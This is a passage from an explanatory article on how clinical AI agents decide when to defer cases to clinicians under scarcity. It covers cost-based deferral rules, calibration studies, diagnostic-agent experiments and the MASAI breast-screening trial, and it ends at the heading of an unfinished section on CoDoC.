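# How clinical decision-support agents should defer unresolved cases to clinicians when clinicians, beds or organs are scarce

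## What deferral is, and the two kinds of scarcity

In clinical decision support, deferral means that software hands a decision to a clinician instead of making it. The clinician who receives the case may have other cases waiting, and the case may concern a bed or an organ that several patients need. A hypothetical night shift illustrates most of the difficulties.

At three in the morning, the software monitoring a medical ward has three cases it cannot resolve. A retired man is due a dose of a blood thinner that is cleared by the kidneys, but nobody has measured his kidney function since Monday. A 19-year-old woman has a fever and falling blood pressure. The software estimates her risk of septic shock at 30%, but she has a rare immune disorder and its training data included almost no one like her. An 84-year-old woman has pneumonia and advanced cancer. Intensive care might extend her life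 by some weeks, many of them on a ventilator, and she has told one daughter that she wants everything done and the other that she has had enough. Only one doctor is on call, and the intensive-care unit has one free bed.

An agent is software that gathers information on a patient and recommends or takes clinical steps; a program that only computes a score is a tool. The agent's deferral rule is the stated condition under which it must hand a case over. The interim action is what the agent does for the patient while it waits for an answer. If it defers the student's case and the doctor needs an hour to answer, the interim action might be to give fluids and take a blood-pressure reading every ten minutes. The default is whatever takes effect, ending the wait, if no answer comes in time. For example, the roofer's dose might lapse at six o'clock. A hospital has to decide on the interim action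 and the default separately.

### Why a case stays unresolved

The roofer's case lacks a fact that someone could obtain, so the agent should ask for a blood test before it takes up the doctor's time. The student's case rests on an unreliable prediction, so it needs a person who can draw on knowledge the model lacks. The widow's case is a value conflict that even a perfect forecast would not resolve, so the choice belongs to the widow if she is able to make it, and otherwise to whoever may lawfully decide for her.

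Research on deferral often runs these together. The usual test gives a model two options, to answer or to abstain, and Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, object that abstaining then covers both the patient whose missing fact a question would supply and the patient who needs a clinician. They gave three language models a further option, to ask for one more item from the patient's record, and ran them on the records of 50 synthetic patients. The models did not sort the cases alike. Qwen still asked for more in half of the cases in which it had already seen the whole record, against 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. (The test did not tell them that nothing was left to ask for.)

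*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways predictions can be unreliable, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when, for instance, patients with the same record have different outcomes, and more data of the same kind will not help. A case is novel when the patient resembles nobody in the training data, as in the student's case. Ambiguity can be hard to tell from a missing fact, since two patients may look the same only because the record lacks a measurement that would distinguish them. If a test could supply that measurement before the decision is due, the agent should treat the case like the roofer's.

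*CURE-AI* (Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, 2026) turns similar distinctions into if-then rules. When the model is uncertain and an input is missing, the system requests the input. When the data are complete and the uncertainty reflects natural biological variation, it tells the clinician so and discourages further tests. When the uncertainty multiplied by the clinical stakes exceeds a limit that the hospital has set, it defers. This is a proposed design that no trial has tested, and it has no rule specifically for value conflicts. The nearest is a rule that sends recommendations that depart from a mandatory protocol to a supervisor if the risk is high enough. If the agent could forecast the widow's course exactly, its uncertainty would be close to zero, and so would the product of uncertainty and stakes, so the deferral rule would not send her case to anyone. A hospital that wants such cases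 to reach a human has to write a separate condition for them.

### Scarce clinicians and scarce beds

Clinician time is scarce when the agent defers more cases than clinicians can review, which creates a backlog of unreviewed cases. Beds, organs and drugs are scarce when there are too few for the patients who need them. Either shortage can occur without the other. For example, a transplant centre may have enough staff to discuss every patient at length but too few kidneys.

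When clinician time is scarce, patients wait for one another. The student's case may keep the doctor from the widow for twenty minutes, and the wait may do harm, but it does not otherwise change what the doctor should decide about her. A shortage of beds does. Suppose the widow wakes and says clearly that she wants intensive care, which would raise her chance of surviving the week from 30% to 40%, and the student's from 60% to 85%. Each patient would be better off in the unit, so an agent that considered each case alone could recommend the bed for both, although only one can have it. If the widow gets it, the student misses a 25-percentage-point increase in the chance of surviving the week.

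If the doctor sees the student first and finds that fluids have restored her blood pressure, the student can be treated on the ward, and the widow can have the bed without depriving anyone else who needs it. The right decision for the widow may therefore change even though nothing about her has. Hospitals in this position need both a deferral rule and an allocation rule for choosing which patient receives the scarce resource. People who agree on every survival figure may still disagree about which factors the allocation rule should include.

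### The basic deferral rule

For one patient considered alone, the standard rule weighs the expected cost of a mistake against the cost of asking. The agent should defer when

cost of an error × (1 − probability of being right) > cost of a review.

Suppose an error carries a loss of 100 and a review a loss of 5, measured in the same unit. At 90% confidence, the expected loss from acting is 10, twice the loss from a review, so the agent defers. At 97%, it is 3, so the agent acts. The threshold is 1 − 5/100, or 95%, where the two losses are equal. Only the ratio of the losses affects the threshold. If the review loss stays at 5, the threshold rises to 99.5% for an error loss of 1,000 and drops to 50% for an error loss of 10.

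But errors are seldom equally harmful. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) give an example in which software predicts whether river water will be warm enough to harm salmon. They assign illustrative losses of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review. If the reviewer never errs, the software may act without review on a prediction of "safe" only if its chance of being wrong is at most 1%, but it may act on a prediction of "harmful" if that chance is at most 33%. Missing a case of sepsis is similarly worse than giving unnecessary antibiotics, so a clinical agent would usually need a stricter threshold for withholding treatment than for giving it.

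A reject option lets a program decline to answer. Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) introduced it for machines that read printed characters, and his *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best rule for trading errors against rejections. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) extended the idea to learning to defer, in which designers train the software on the joint performance of the machine and the human who takes over from it. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) supplied a training objective with firmer mathematical guarantees.

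### What the rule assumes

The arithmetic above holds only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, the clinician is right, review is immediately available, and the hospital can treat its patients one at a time, and none of these conditions can be relied on during the night shift.

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right. If the agent states 96% confidence in each of 100 cases and is calibrated, 96 of its answers are right. The four errors produce a total loss of 400, compared with 500 for reviewing all 100 cases, so acting is better. If only 80 of the answers are right, the 20 errors produce a loss of 2,000, but the rule still sends none of the cases to a doctor because it uses only the stated confidence.

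Language models vary a great deal in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. Mistral-7B stated an average confidence of 98.7% and got 49.8% of the questions right. GPT-5 stated 80.9% and got 82.8% right, which looks good enough for the rule. The researchers then replaced the right answer to every question with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option in only 19.2% of cases, and its stated confidence still averaged 69%. So a model can be well calibrated on complete questions and badly calibrated when something is missing, which is exactly when a deferral rule is needed. All five are older models, and newer ones may do better.

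Calibration is also not enough. An agent that is right in 90% of cases and states 90% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 95% makes it defer every patient. Confidence has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in eight open-weight models that examined brain scans for tumours or other gross abnormalities. On scans from patients treated for glioma, a brain tumour, no threshold kept the error rate among accepted answers at or below 5% for any of the models, even though the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the results. Gemma-4-12B, which did best at a looser limit of 10%, stated 96.9% confidence on average when it reported a tumour correctly and 97.0% when it reported one wrongly. The usual kind of recalibration would not fix this, because it rescales the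 confidence values without changing their order.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) reports the same flat confidence in dermatology. Three models' average confidence in their leading diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of five, and it barely changed with the difficulty of the case. Averages can also mislead by hiding differences between groups of patients. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites work by Lechuga Lopez and colleagues in which a small overall calibration error concealed a larger one for under-represented conditions, and abstention harmed patients with those conditions. The student with the rare immune disorder could be at risk of the same harm.

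The rule also assumes that the reviewing clinician is never wrong. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the same comparison of costs, makes this assumption explicitly. If clinicians can be wrong, the cost of deferring includes their mistakes as well as the review. Suppose a review costs 5, a mistake costs 100 whoever makes it, and the clinician is right with probability *a*. The agent should then defer when 100 × (1 − *p*) > 5 + 100 × (1 − *a*), where *p* is its own probability of being right. The threshold falls from 95% to 90% if the clinician is right 95% of the time, and to 75% if the clinician is right 80% of the time.

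The benefit of deferring depends on the clinician's accuracy on the deferred cases, which may be harder than the rest. Yu and colleagues prove that handing over a set of cases raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often on that set than the software would have been. In a medical example from Madras and colleagues, a model detects melanomas without pigment poorly, but the doctor detects them even less well, so the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

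Deferral may change how the clinician decides. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure in written cases based on real ones. They focused on decisions where the AI's prediction was nearly always wrong. Clinicians without AI chose correctly 62% of the time, and those who saw the faulty predictions did so 50% of the time. Replacing a faulty prediction with a message that the model was deferring recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who read that message left patients without needed treatment significantly more often than clinicians who had no AI. A hospital that estimates *a* from clinicians working without AI may therefore misestimate it, and undertreatment can be the more dangerous mistake in this condition.

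A review may not be available at once, because the doctor on the night shift may be busy in the emergency department. A review with a penalty of 5 at noon can have a far larger one at three in the morning, because the student may get worse while she waits and each case in the line delays the next. Saketos and colleagues add a penalty for every round a case waits. If the experts clear each deferred case before the next round, no line forms and this penalty never applies. If they can't, the best threshold changes with the backlog.

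The remaining assumption is that patients' cases can be settled one at a time. When only clinician time is short, the basic rule needs little change. Yu and colleagues show that if reviewers have time for *k* cases, the software should estimate how much each case would benefit from review, rank the cases by that benefit, and hand over the top *k*. Their proof requires the benefit of reviewing one case to stay the same whichever other cases are reviewed. With one bed on the ward, it changes, because the value of reviewing the widow's case depends on whether the student needs the bed, and the doctor may learn that only by reviewing the student's case. Suppose the agent is well calibrated and 97% sure that intensive care would help the widow. Under the basic rule, it books the last bed for her. It is very probably right about the widow, but if the student needs the bed an hour later, the student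 is harmed, and the rule would not have counted that harm however confident the agent was about the widow.

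## When an agent should stop: two experiments on diagnosis and prognosis

Even with only one patient and a free bed for her, an agent has to judge when it knows enough to act. If it stops too early, it may be wrong, but ordering more tests or handing the case over takes up someone's time. Two teams have run experiments on this judgment. Yang and Wu studied it in their test of models that could ask questions as well as answer or defer. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, built an agent that assigns a probability to every option, and measured how well its confidence separated right diagnoses from wrong ones.

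### Diagnosing, asking or deferring

Yang and Wu tested three models, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 50 patients with 49 different diseases. The patients came from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patient records for testing diagnostic software. Each model was given each patient's record four times, with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence, which makes 200 states.

In each state, a model could name a disease from a fixed list, request more information, or defer. If it requested information, it was shown the questions still answerable from the record, chose one, and received the answer. It then had to diagnose or defer.

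The prompt for the first choice did not indicate whether any evidence was missing, or how much. Without this precaution the test would have been much easier, because seeing ten unanswered questions could prompt a model to ask one of them even when it already has enough facts for a diagnosis.

At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states. Their first choices divided as follows.

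| Model | Diagnose | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

The last column represents workload for a hospital. From the same records, GPT would have sent 51 cases directly to a clinician, and Gemini would have sent 3. The models still disagreed in 37 of the 50 states that contained all the evidence. As the evidence grew, Qwen's rate of asking fell only from 80% to the 50% reported earlier for complete records.

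Part of the disagreement may come from the settings. GPT ran with its reasoning turned off, while Yang and Wu left the other two models on their providers' defaults. The instructions may also have contributed. Yang and Wu told the models to diagnose when the evidence was sufficient, but how much evidence is sufficient depends on how bad a mistake would be, and the prompt didn't specify that.

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave models written cases and asked how likely each patient was to need emergency care. In a separate query, they asked what the patient should do. By comparing the two answers, they worked out how much more weight each model gave to a missed emergency than to an unnecessary referral. When this ratio was left unstated, it varied between models and with how much reasoning a model did.

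They then stated the ratio in the prompt. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it referred rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Some of the smaller models hardly changed their referrals when they ran without reasoning. This study covered emergency department referrals, and Yang and Wu did not test whether stating the ratio would bring their three models closer together. But a hospital that leaves the ratio out of the prompt is accepting whatever ratio the model applies.

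### What the extra question was worth

Asking is useful only if the answer improves what happens next. Yang and Wu checked this in the 105 states where Qwen asked and the record still contained unrevealed information. They compared the item Qwen chose with one drawn at random from the same list.

Qwen went on to diagnose in 67.62% of the states after an item it had chosen itself and in 57.14% after a random item. One statistical method gave a 95% interval of 0.95 to 20 percentage points for the difference, which just excludes zero. Another gave p = .052, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance. Yang and Wu treat the effect as inconclusive.

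Qwen made 71 diagnoses after its own questions and 60 after random ones. Of the eleven extra diagnoses, six were right and five were wrong, so choosing the question made Qwen diagnose more often but not clearly more accurately. In 24 of the 105 states, the random draw picked the same question as Qwen. If a right diagnosis ranks above deferral and deferral above a wrong diagnosis, Qwen's question led to the better outcome in 16 of the other 81 states, the random question did in 16, and the two tied in 49. Yang and Wu made only one random draw per state, so repeated draws might shift these figures somewhat.

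They also ran Qwen on the same 200 states with only two options, to diagnose or to abstain.

| Options given to Qwen | Right diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | No diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose or abstain | 105 | 32 | 63 abstentions |
| Diagnose, ask or defer | 78 | 30 | 67 deferrals, 25 impossible requests |

With the option to ask, Qwen either got the diagnosis right or deferred in 14 of the 32 states that the simpler version had misdiagnosed. But it no longer gave the right diagnosis in 43 of the 105 states that the simpler version had got right. The error rate went from 16.0% to 15.0%, a difference well within chance. At most 18 of the 30 wrong diagnoses were old errors, so at least 12 were new, in states where the simpler version had been right or had abstained.

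If the 25 cases in which the agent requested information that did not exist also go to a clinician, the version with three options hands over 92 cases, compared with 63 for the version that cannot ask. That is 29 more reviews for two fewer errors. At the illustrative losses used earlier, 100 for an error and 5 for a review, the totals are 3,460 with the option to ask and 3,515 without it. These totals are close, and they assign no loss to the 105 questions that were answered. In DDXPlus the answer is already on file, but on a ward a nurse may have to draw blood at night to get it.

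With complete records, Qwen's errors fell from 9 in 50 to 2 in 50 when it had the option to ask, at least partly because it made far fewer diagnoses. It made 44 diagnoses in those states when it could only diagnose or abstain, and at most 25 when it could also ask.

Asking is still reasonable when a test can supply the missing fact, as it can for the man on the blood thinner. The model was weak at deciding when to ask and what to ask for, and a hospital could make some of those decisions in advance. For example, the hospital could list the facts that each kind of decision requires, such as a kidney result from the past day, and let the agent request a listed fact only if the record lacks it. This rule would have prevented Qwen's 25 impossible requests.

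The experiment cannot show which model chose best, because DDXPlus gives the true disease for every patient but nobody has recorded which patients a clinician should have seen. GPT's 51 immediate deferrals may have been too many, or Gemini's 3 may have been too few.

Other recent tests suggest that answering too readily is the more common fault. Yang and Wu cite Machcha and colleagues (2026), who found that a medical model can be good at diagnosis but not at abstaining. They also cite Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), who found that models often commit to an answer even when their benchmark, MedQAbstain, gives them an explicit option to abstain. Similarly, GPT-5 in the examination study seldom chose "insufficient information" when it was the right answer. Prompting models to ask more questions does not reliably fix this, and on MediQ, an earlier benchmark by Li and colleagues (2024), models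 told to ask follow-up questions made worse diagnoses.

### An agent that puts a number on each option

Bao and colleagues' agent, Decision2Care, uses probabilities and fixed rules, rather than free text, to decide when to stop. A decision model estimates the probabilities from what is known about the patient, and a controller, an ordinary program, applies the rules to them.

Some questions have named options. For the next step in a work-up, these might be a physical examination, laboratory tests, imaging or a final diagnosis. The model gives each option a probability, and the controller carries out the most probable one. Other questions are yes-or-no, such as whether to order a particular blood test now, and the controller orders the test if the probability of "yes" is at least 50%. The results go into the record and the next round begins. The work-up normally ends when "final diagnosis"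 becomes the most probable next step.

One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen soon after having the gallbladder removed. From the history alone, the agent assigned a probability of 89% to an inflamed gallbladder, even though the organ was gone, and 5% to pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. An abdominal scan raised the probability of embolism, the correct diagnosis, to 45%, and a chest scan raised it to 96%. Because the agent stores these probabilities at every step, a reviewer can find the result that changed the diagnosis, remove it, and rerun the work-up.

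The researchers tested the agent on the records of 546 emergency admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, covering 12 diseases. It averaged 86.5% accuracy over five runs and took about two seconds per work-up. MIRA-v2, an agent that reasons in text, was 86.1% to 91.7% accurate, depending on its language model, and took more than 90 seconds.

To decide which cases to defer, the researchers added a final yes-or-no question about whether the proposed diagnosis was the main diagnosis for the admission. They used the probability of "yes" as the agent's confidence and set a threshold of 0.70 so that the agent would keep about half of the cases. In the run they analysed most closely, the agent kept 269 of the 546 cases (49.3%) and was right in 265 of those (98.5%).

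These confidence values are useful for ranking cases, but they are not calibrated probabilities. A randomly chosen correct diagnosis has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 83% of the time. Yet the average confidence was only 65%, far below the actual accuracy. An agent that applied the 95% threshold from the earlier example to Decision2Care's raw numbers would hand over at least 398 of the 546 cases, most of them correctly diagnosed. As Bao and colleagues also say, a hospital would have to find the threshold by testing the agent on its own patients.

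This problem is milder than the flat confidence of the models that read brain scans, because Decision2Care ranks its cases usefully and only the scale of its confidence needs correcting.

MIRA-v2 instead gets its signal by working up each case five times and measuring how far the five diagnoses agree. Among the 269 cases with the most agreement, it made 9, 5 or 3 errors, depending on the language model, compared with 4 for Decision2Care. Repetition can therefore work about as well as asking for a confidence value, but it takes several times as much computation. It also fails for a system that repeats its mistakes. Decision2Care reached the same diagnosis in all five runs for 451 of the 546 patients, and agreement between its runs was no better than chance at finding its errors.

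Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) had already met the same difficulty in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained 50 neural networks for each diagnostic task and looked for patients on whom the networks disagreed. On chest X-rays, all 50 gave the same diagnosis for any given patient, so disagreement flagged nobody. The 50 probabilities still differed, so they trained a further network on them to choose which patients to defer.

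Confidence should also fall when the evidence gets worse. Bao and colleagues withheld the patient's history and ran the work-ups again. Accuracy dropped from 86.5% to 59.4%, but the agent kept fewer cases, 35.1% instead of about half, and its diagnosis was right in 97.5% of those. In a harder test, they replaced the decisive results with normal ones, as if the laboratory had mixed up the samples. Accuracy fell to 22.2%. The agent kept only 4.2% of the cases, about 23 per run, but roughly one in six of these diagnoses was wrong. It had no way to detect that the results were false, but it still identified most of the cases it could not diagnose.

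### What deferring half of the cases would cost

If the agent keeps 269 cases, clinicians have to review the other 277, which contain 67 of the agent's 71 errors. By this rough arithmetic, clinicians would do about four reviews for every error they found, and in 210 of the reviews the diagnosis would already be right. The counts were similar across runs, with the agent keeping 269 to 273 cases and making 4 to 6 errors among them.

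The benefit of each extra review falls steeply, which the average does not show. Bao and colleagues report the errors at several thresholds, and the bands below show the difference in errors between each threshold and the next.

| Agent's confidence | Cases | Errors | Reviews per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 30% of cases | 164 | 52 | 3 |
| Above these, but below 0.70 | 113 | 15 | 8 |
| From 0.70 to just under 0.80 | 121 | 3 | 40 |
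| 0.80 and above | 148 | 1 | 148 |

With the earlier losses of 100 for an error and 5 for a review, checking cases is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 20 reviews to find an error. A threshold of 0.70 is about right for those losses. If the loss from an error is 1,000, the limit rises to 200 reviews and clinicians should check every case. If it is 10, the limit falls to two and they should check none. This assumes that the reviewing clinician is never wrong.

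The agent's 49.3% autonomous share also depends heavily on the mix of patients. Appendicitis made up 148 of the 546 admissions, and the agent kept 130 of those cases without error. Without appendicitis, its autonomous share falls to 139 of 398, or about 35%. It kept only one of 21 pneumonia cases and none of the 13 heart failure cases. A hospital that sends suspected appendicitis elsewhere would therefore save much less clinician time with the same agent and threshold.

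### The four confident errors

All four errors the agent kept involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas. In each case, a single imaging report raised the agent's confidence from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85. When the researchers removed the report and repeated the diagnosis, the agent got three of the four right.

The exception was a patient with pancreatitis caused by gallstones. The ultrasound report described the findings as compatible with an inflamed gallbladder, and the agent adopted that as its diagnosis. It never ordered pancreatic enzymes, the usual test for pancreatitis, although the hospital's record contained one of them, lipase. When the researchers added the lipase result, the agent kept the wrong diagnosis, but its confidence fell to 0.62, below the threshold, so it would have deferred. The agent failed to defer because it had not ordered this test,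 so a deferral rule based on confidence is reliable only if the agent orders the right tests first.

In the other three cases, the hospital had recorded an inflamed gallbladder. The agent coded one patient as having gallstones without inflammation and another as having a blocked bile duct. The third patient had a scan the day after surgeons removed the gallbladder. The scan report described bleeding, and the agent coded blood in the abdomen. The hospital's main diagnosis was the inflammation that had led to the operation, so this error may reflect a different choice of main diagnosis more than a misreading of the patient.

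A sudden rise in the agent's confidence is usually a good sign. The scan that revealed the pulmonary embolism produced one, and across the 546 admissions new evidence changed the leading disease from wrong to right in about 124 cases per run, and from right to wrong in 4. If the agent deferred whenever one report lifted its confidence above the threshold, clinicians would mostly be confirming correct diagnoses. Bao and colleagues suggest a narrower check, which they did not test. Decision2Care reads the radiologist's report but not the scan, so a second model that reads images could examine the scan when a single report drives the diagnosis. For the pancreatitis case, a fixed requirement to measure lipase in patients with upper abdominal pain would have been simpler.

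### Whether clinicians do better on the cases they receive

Finding an error is useful only if the clinician corrects it. When Liu and colleagues scored their system as a whole, they assumed that clinicians would correct every error, and so counted every deferred patient as correctly diagnosed.

Decision2Care was right in 210 of the 277 cases it would have deferred, or 76%. At the same losses, deferring these cases is worthwhile only if the clinician is right in at least 81% of them. No one has tested clinicians on these 277 cases. The closest figure comes from an earlier study by Ferber and colleagues, which Bao and colleagues use for comparison. In that study, four board-certified physicians worked up 290 admissions from an overlapping benchmark and were right in 77.6%. The sample mixed easy and hard cases, so physicians might well do worse on the half that were hard for the agent. But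 a clinician who can see the agent's work-up might do better than one without it.

The comparison varies by disease. The agent would have deferred 20 pneumonia cases, of which it had diagnosed 9 (45%) correctly. The physicians were right in 58% of their pneumonia cases, so deferral probably helps. The agent would also have deferred 17 urinary infections, of which it had diagnosed 14 (82%) correctly, while the physicians were right in 60% of theirs. If the physicians did no better on the deferred patients, deferral would lose about four correct diagnoses and use up 17 reviews. A single confidence threshold for all 12 diseases treats the pneumonia and the urinary infections alike. These numbers are small and come from different sets of patients, so they can only illustrate the point.

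Bao and colleagues did compare the agent with clinicians on a different task, predicting death. Both assessed the same 72 patients, who had serious conditions such as sepsis, brain haemorrhage and pulmonary embolism. Three intensive-care clinicians used the records available eight hours after arrival to predict whether each patient would be alive 90 days later. The clinicians had every record, typically 124 per patient, while the agent had read about half. They made their predictions before seeing the agent's, so they could not have copied its mistakes.

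The agent was wrong in 33 of the 72 cases. In 20 of these, at least two of the three clinicians were also wrong, and in 10 all three were. If the hospital had handed all 33 to the clinicians and followed the majority, it would have corrected 13.

The researchers deliberately oversampled the agent's errors, which made up 46% of the sample, compared with 26% of the full set of patients. The sample therefore does not show how often the agent is wrong. The agent also had not chosen to defer these cases. For cases the agent got wrong, the sample does show how often experienced people given the same file were wrong too, though that proportion could differ in an ordinary mix of patients.

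The clinicians' mistakes were concentrated in the cases that the agent got wrong. Their published error rates imply that the three clinicians made 80 wrong predictions out of 216, including 50 to 63 in the 33 cases that the agent got wrong. They were therefore wrong 51% to 64% of the time where the agent was wrong, and 15% to 26% of the time where it was right. (These are ranges because the paper does not report in how many of the 13 remaining cases one clinician was wrong.) Clinicians' accuracy across all patients would therefore overstate their accuracy on the patients for whom they would be correcting the agent.

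Missed records explain little of this, because the agent had read 93% of the available records that the clinicians marked as essential. More likely, some of the deaths were hard for anyone to foresee after eight hours. The clinicians rated half of their own 90-day predictions as unsure.

Waiting may help more than a second opinion when the deciding fact does not exist yet. In a separate test, the agent predicted deaths in intensive care from a growing set of records. For patients with a brain haemorrhage, its chance of ranking a patient who died as at higher risk than one who survived rose from 79% with two hours of records to 87% with twelve. For patients with kidney injury, it fell from 77% to 72%. So an agent facing an unpredictable case might do best to watch the patient and predict again later, if treatment can wait and later records are known to improve predictions for that disease.

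It also matters which clinician receives the case. One of the three clinicians was right in 52 of the 72 cases, while the others were right in 43 and 41. Only the first was clearly better than the agent at ranking patients by their risk of dying within 90 days. A deferral rule that assumes all clinicians are equally skilled would ignore this difference.

The experiment probably understates what clinicians can contribute, because it gave them only the file. A doctor on the ward can examine the patient, notice that she looks sicker than her results suggest, or ask her daughter what happened last night. A doctor can also help make decisions that a forecast cannot settle, such as whether an 84-year-old with advanced cancer should go on a ventilator. A hard case is worth a clinician's time not simply because it is hard, but when the clinician knows the disease better, can find out something the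 agent cannot, or has the authority to make a choice the agent should not make. The agent's confidence measures none of these, so a hospital that sets its threshold on confidence alone will send clinicians some cases on which they are no more likely to be right than the agent was.

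## Breast screening with too few radiologists

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a breast screening system during patients' care, whereas the experiments on diagnosis and prognosis used stored records, so their thresholds did not affect any patient's care. In the trial, a machine score determined whether one or two radiologists would read a woman's images. The researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to this system or to ordinary screening.

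### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram (breast x-ray). Nearly all mammograms are normal. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, finding one more cancer takes about 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists.

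One unit in Malmö read all the screening images for the trial. In its ordinary double reading, the second radiologist sees the first one's assessment. Either can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

In the other arm, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas after reading the images without them. The software flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations separately, and the radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

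Transpara is a tool rather than an agent. Its makers set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score, so the score is a ranking, not a probability of cancer. The software produced no score for 368 women, and their examinations got the standard double reading, so the default after a software failure was more human attention.

The ranking worked well. Lång and colleagues published the cancers found at each score among the first 39,996 women in the AI arm. (The table omits 306 women without a score, none of whom had a cancer detected.)

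| Score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |

### What the trial found

The trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening...* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. The main result came in January 2026, when *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading...* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

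| | AI-supported | Double reading | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior to double reading, which they defined as at most 20% more interval cancers. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the upper end was just inside that margin, but the result does not establish that interval cancers fell. Gommers and her co-authors told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was not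 large enough to show superiority.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI (95% interval 76.4 to 84.2) and 73.8% without it (68.9 to 78.3). But sensitivity can overstate the benefit of a system that finds many harmless cancers, since each one counts as a success. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the published rates imply only 11 fewer interval cancers, which appear between rounds (82 with AI and 93 without). Some of the remaining extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next round, and some might never have caused trouble. Reassuringly, 53 of the 76 were invasive, and low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase. Later screening rounds should show how many of the early detections mattered.

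The trial also removed the second reader for most women, gave radiologists a risk score, and marked suspicious areas for them, all at the same time. Removing a reader would not be expected to increase detection, so the gain probably came from the score and the marks. Hernström and colleagues compare MASAI with two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which software combined with a single reader found only 4–5% more cancers than double reading. They suggest that the different software, and the radiologists' access to its output while reading, may explain MASAI's larger gain. A screening programme that copied the rule for assigning one or two readers but left out the marks could not count on the same result.

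### A rule that grades human attention

Every examination in MASAI had at least one human reader, so the software decided none alone. The deferral rule determined whether an examination got one reader or two. A wrong score therefore did less harm than it would have if the software had worked alone, because a woman whose cancer got a low score lost the second reader but still had the first.

That reader could also refer a case to a consensus meeting. Meetings were about as common in both arms, covering 3.8% of examinations in the AI arm and 3.7% in the other, although the researchers had worried that radiologists reading alone would be anxious and refer more cases, which would use up some of the time saved. Radiologists also overruled the software. They recalled only 38.9% of the examinations it placed in the riskiest 1%, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them.

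The obvious next step would be to let the software clear low-scoring examinations without a radiologist. Among the first 39,996 women, radiologists read 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers in them. Leaving these examinations unread would have cut total readings from about 46,000 to about 16,000 and spared 253 women a false alarm, 41% of the false alarms in that arm.

MASAI cannot show that this would be safe. The radiologists who found the six cancers knew that the score was low and had no marks to guide them, so they may have looked less closely than usual. The researchers hoped that a low score would make radiologists more reluctant to recall women, which would reduce false alarms. There could therefore have been more than six visible cancers among these women.

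The radiologists also used information that was not in the image. They recalled 114 women with scores of 1 to 9 because the women had reported a symptom such as a lump. A programme that left low-scoring images unread would need some other way to identify these women. It would also lose the chance to notice if the software began missing cancers, since nobody would look at the images the software cleared.

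### CoDoC: learning where the clinician is more reliable

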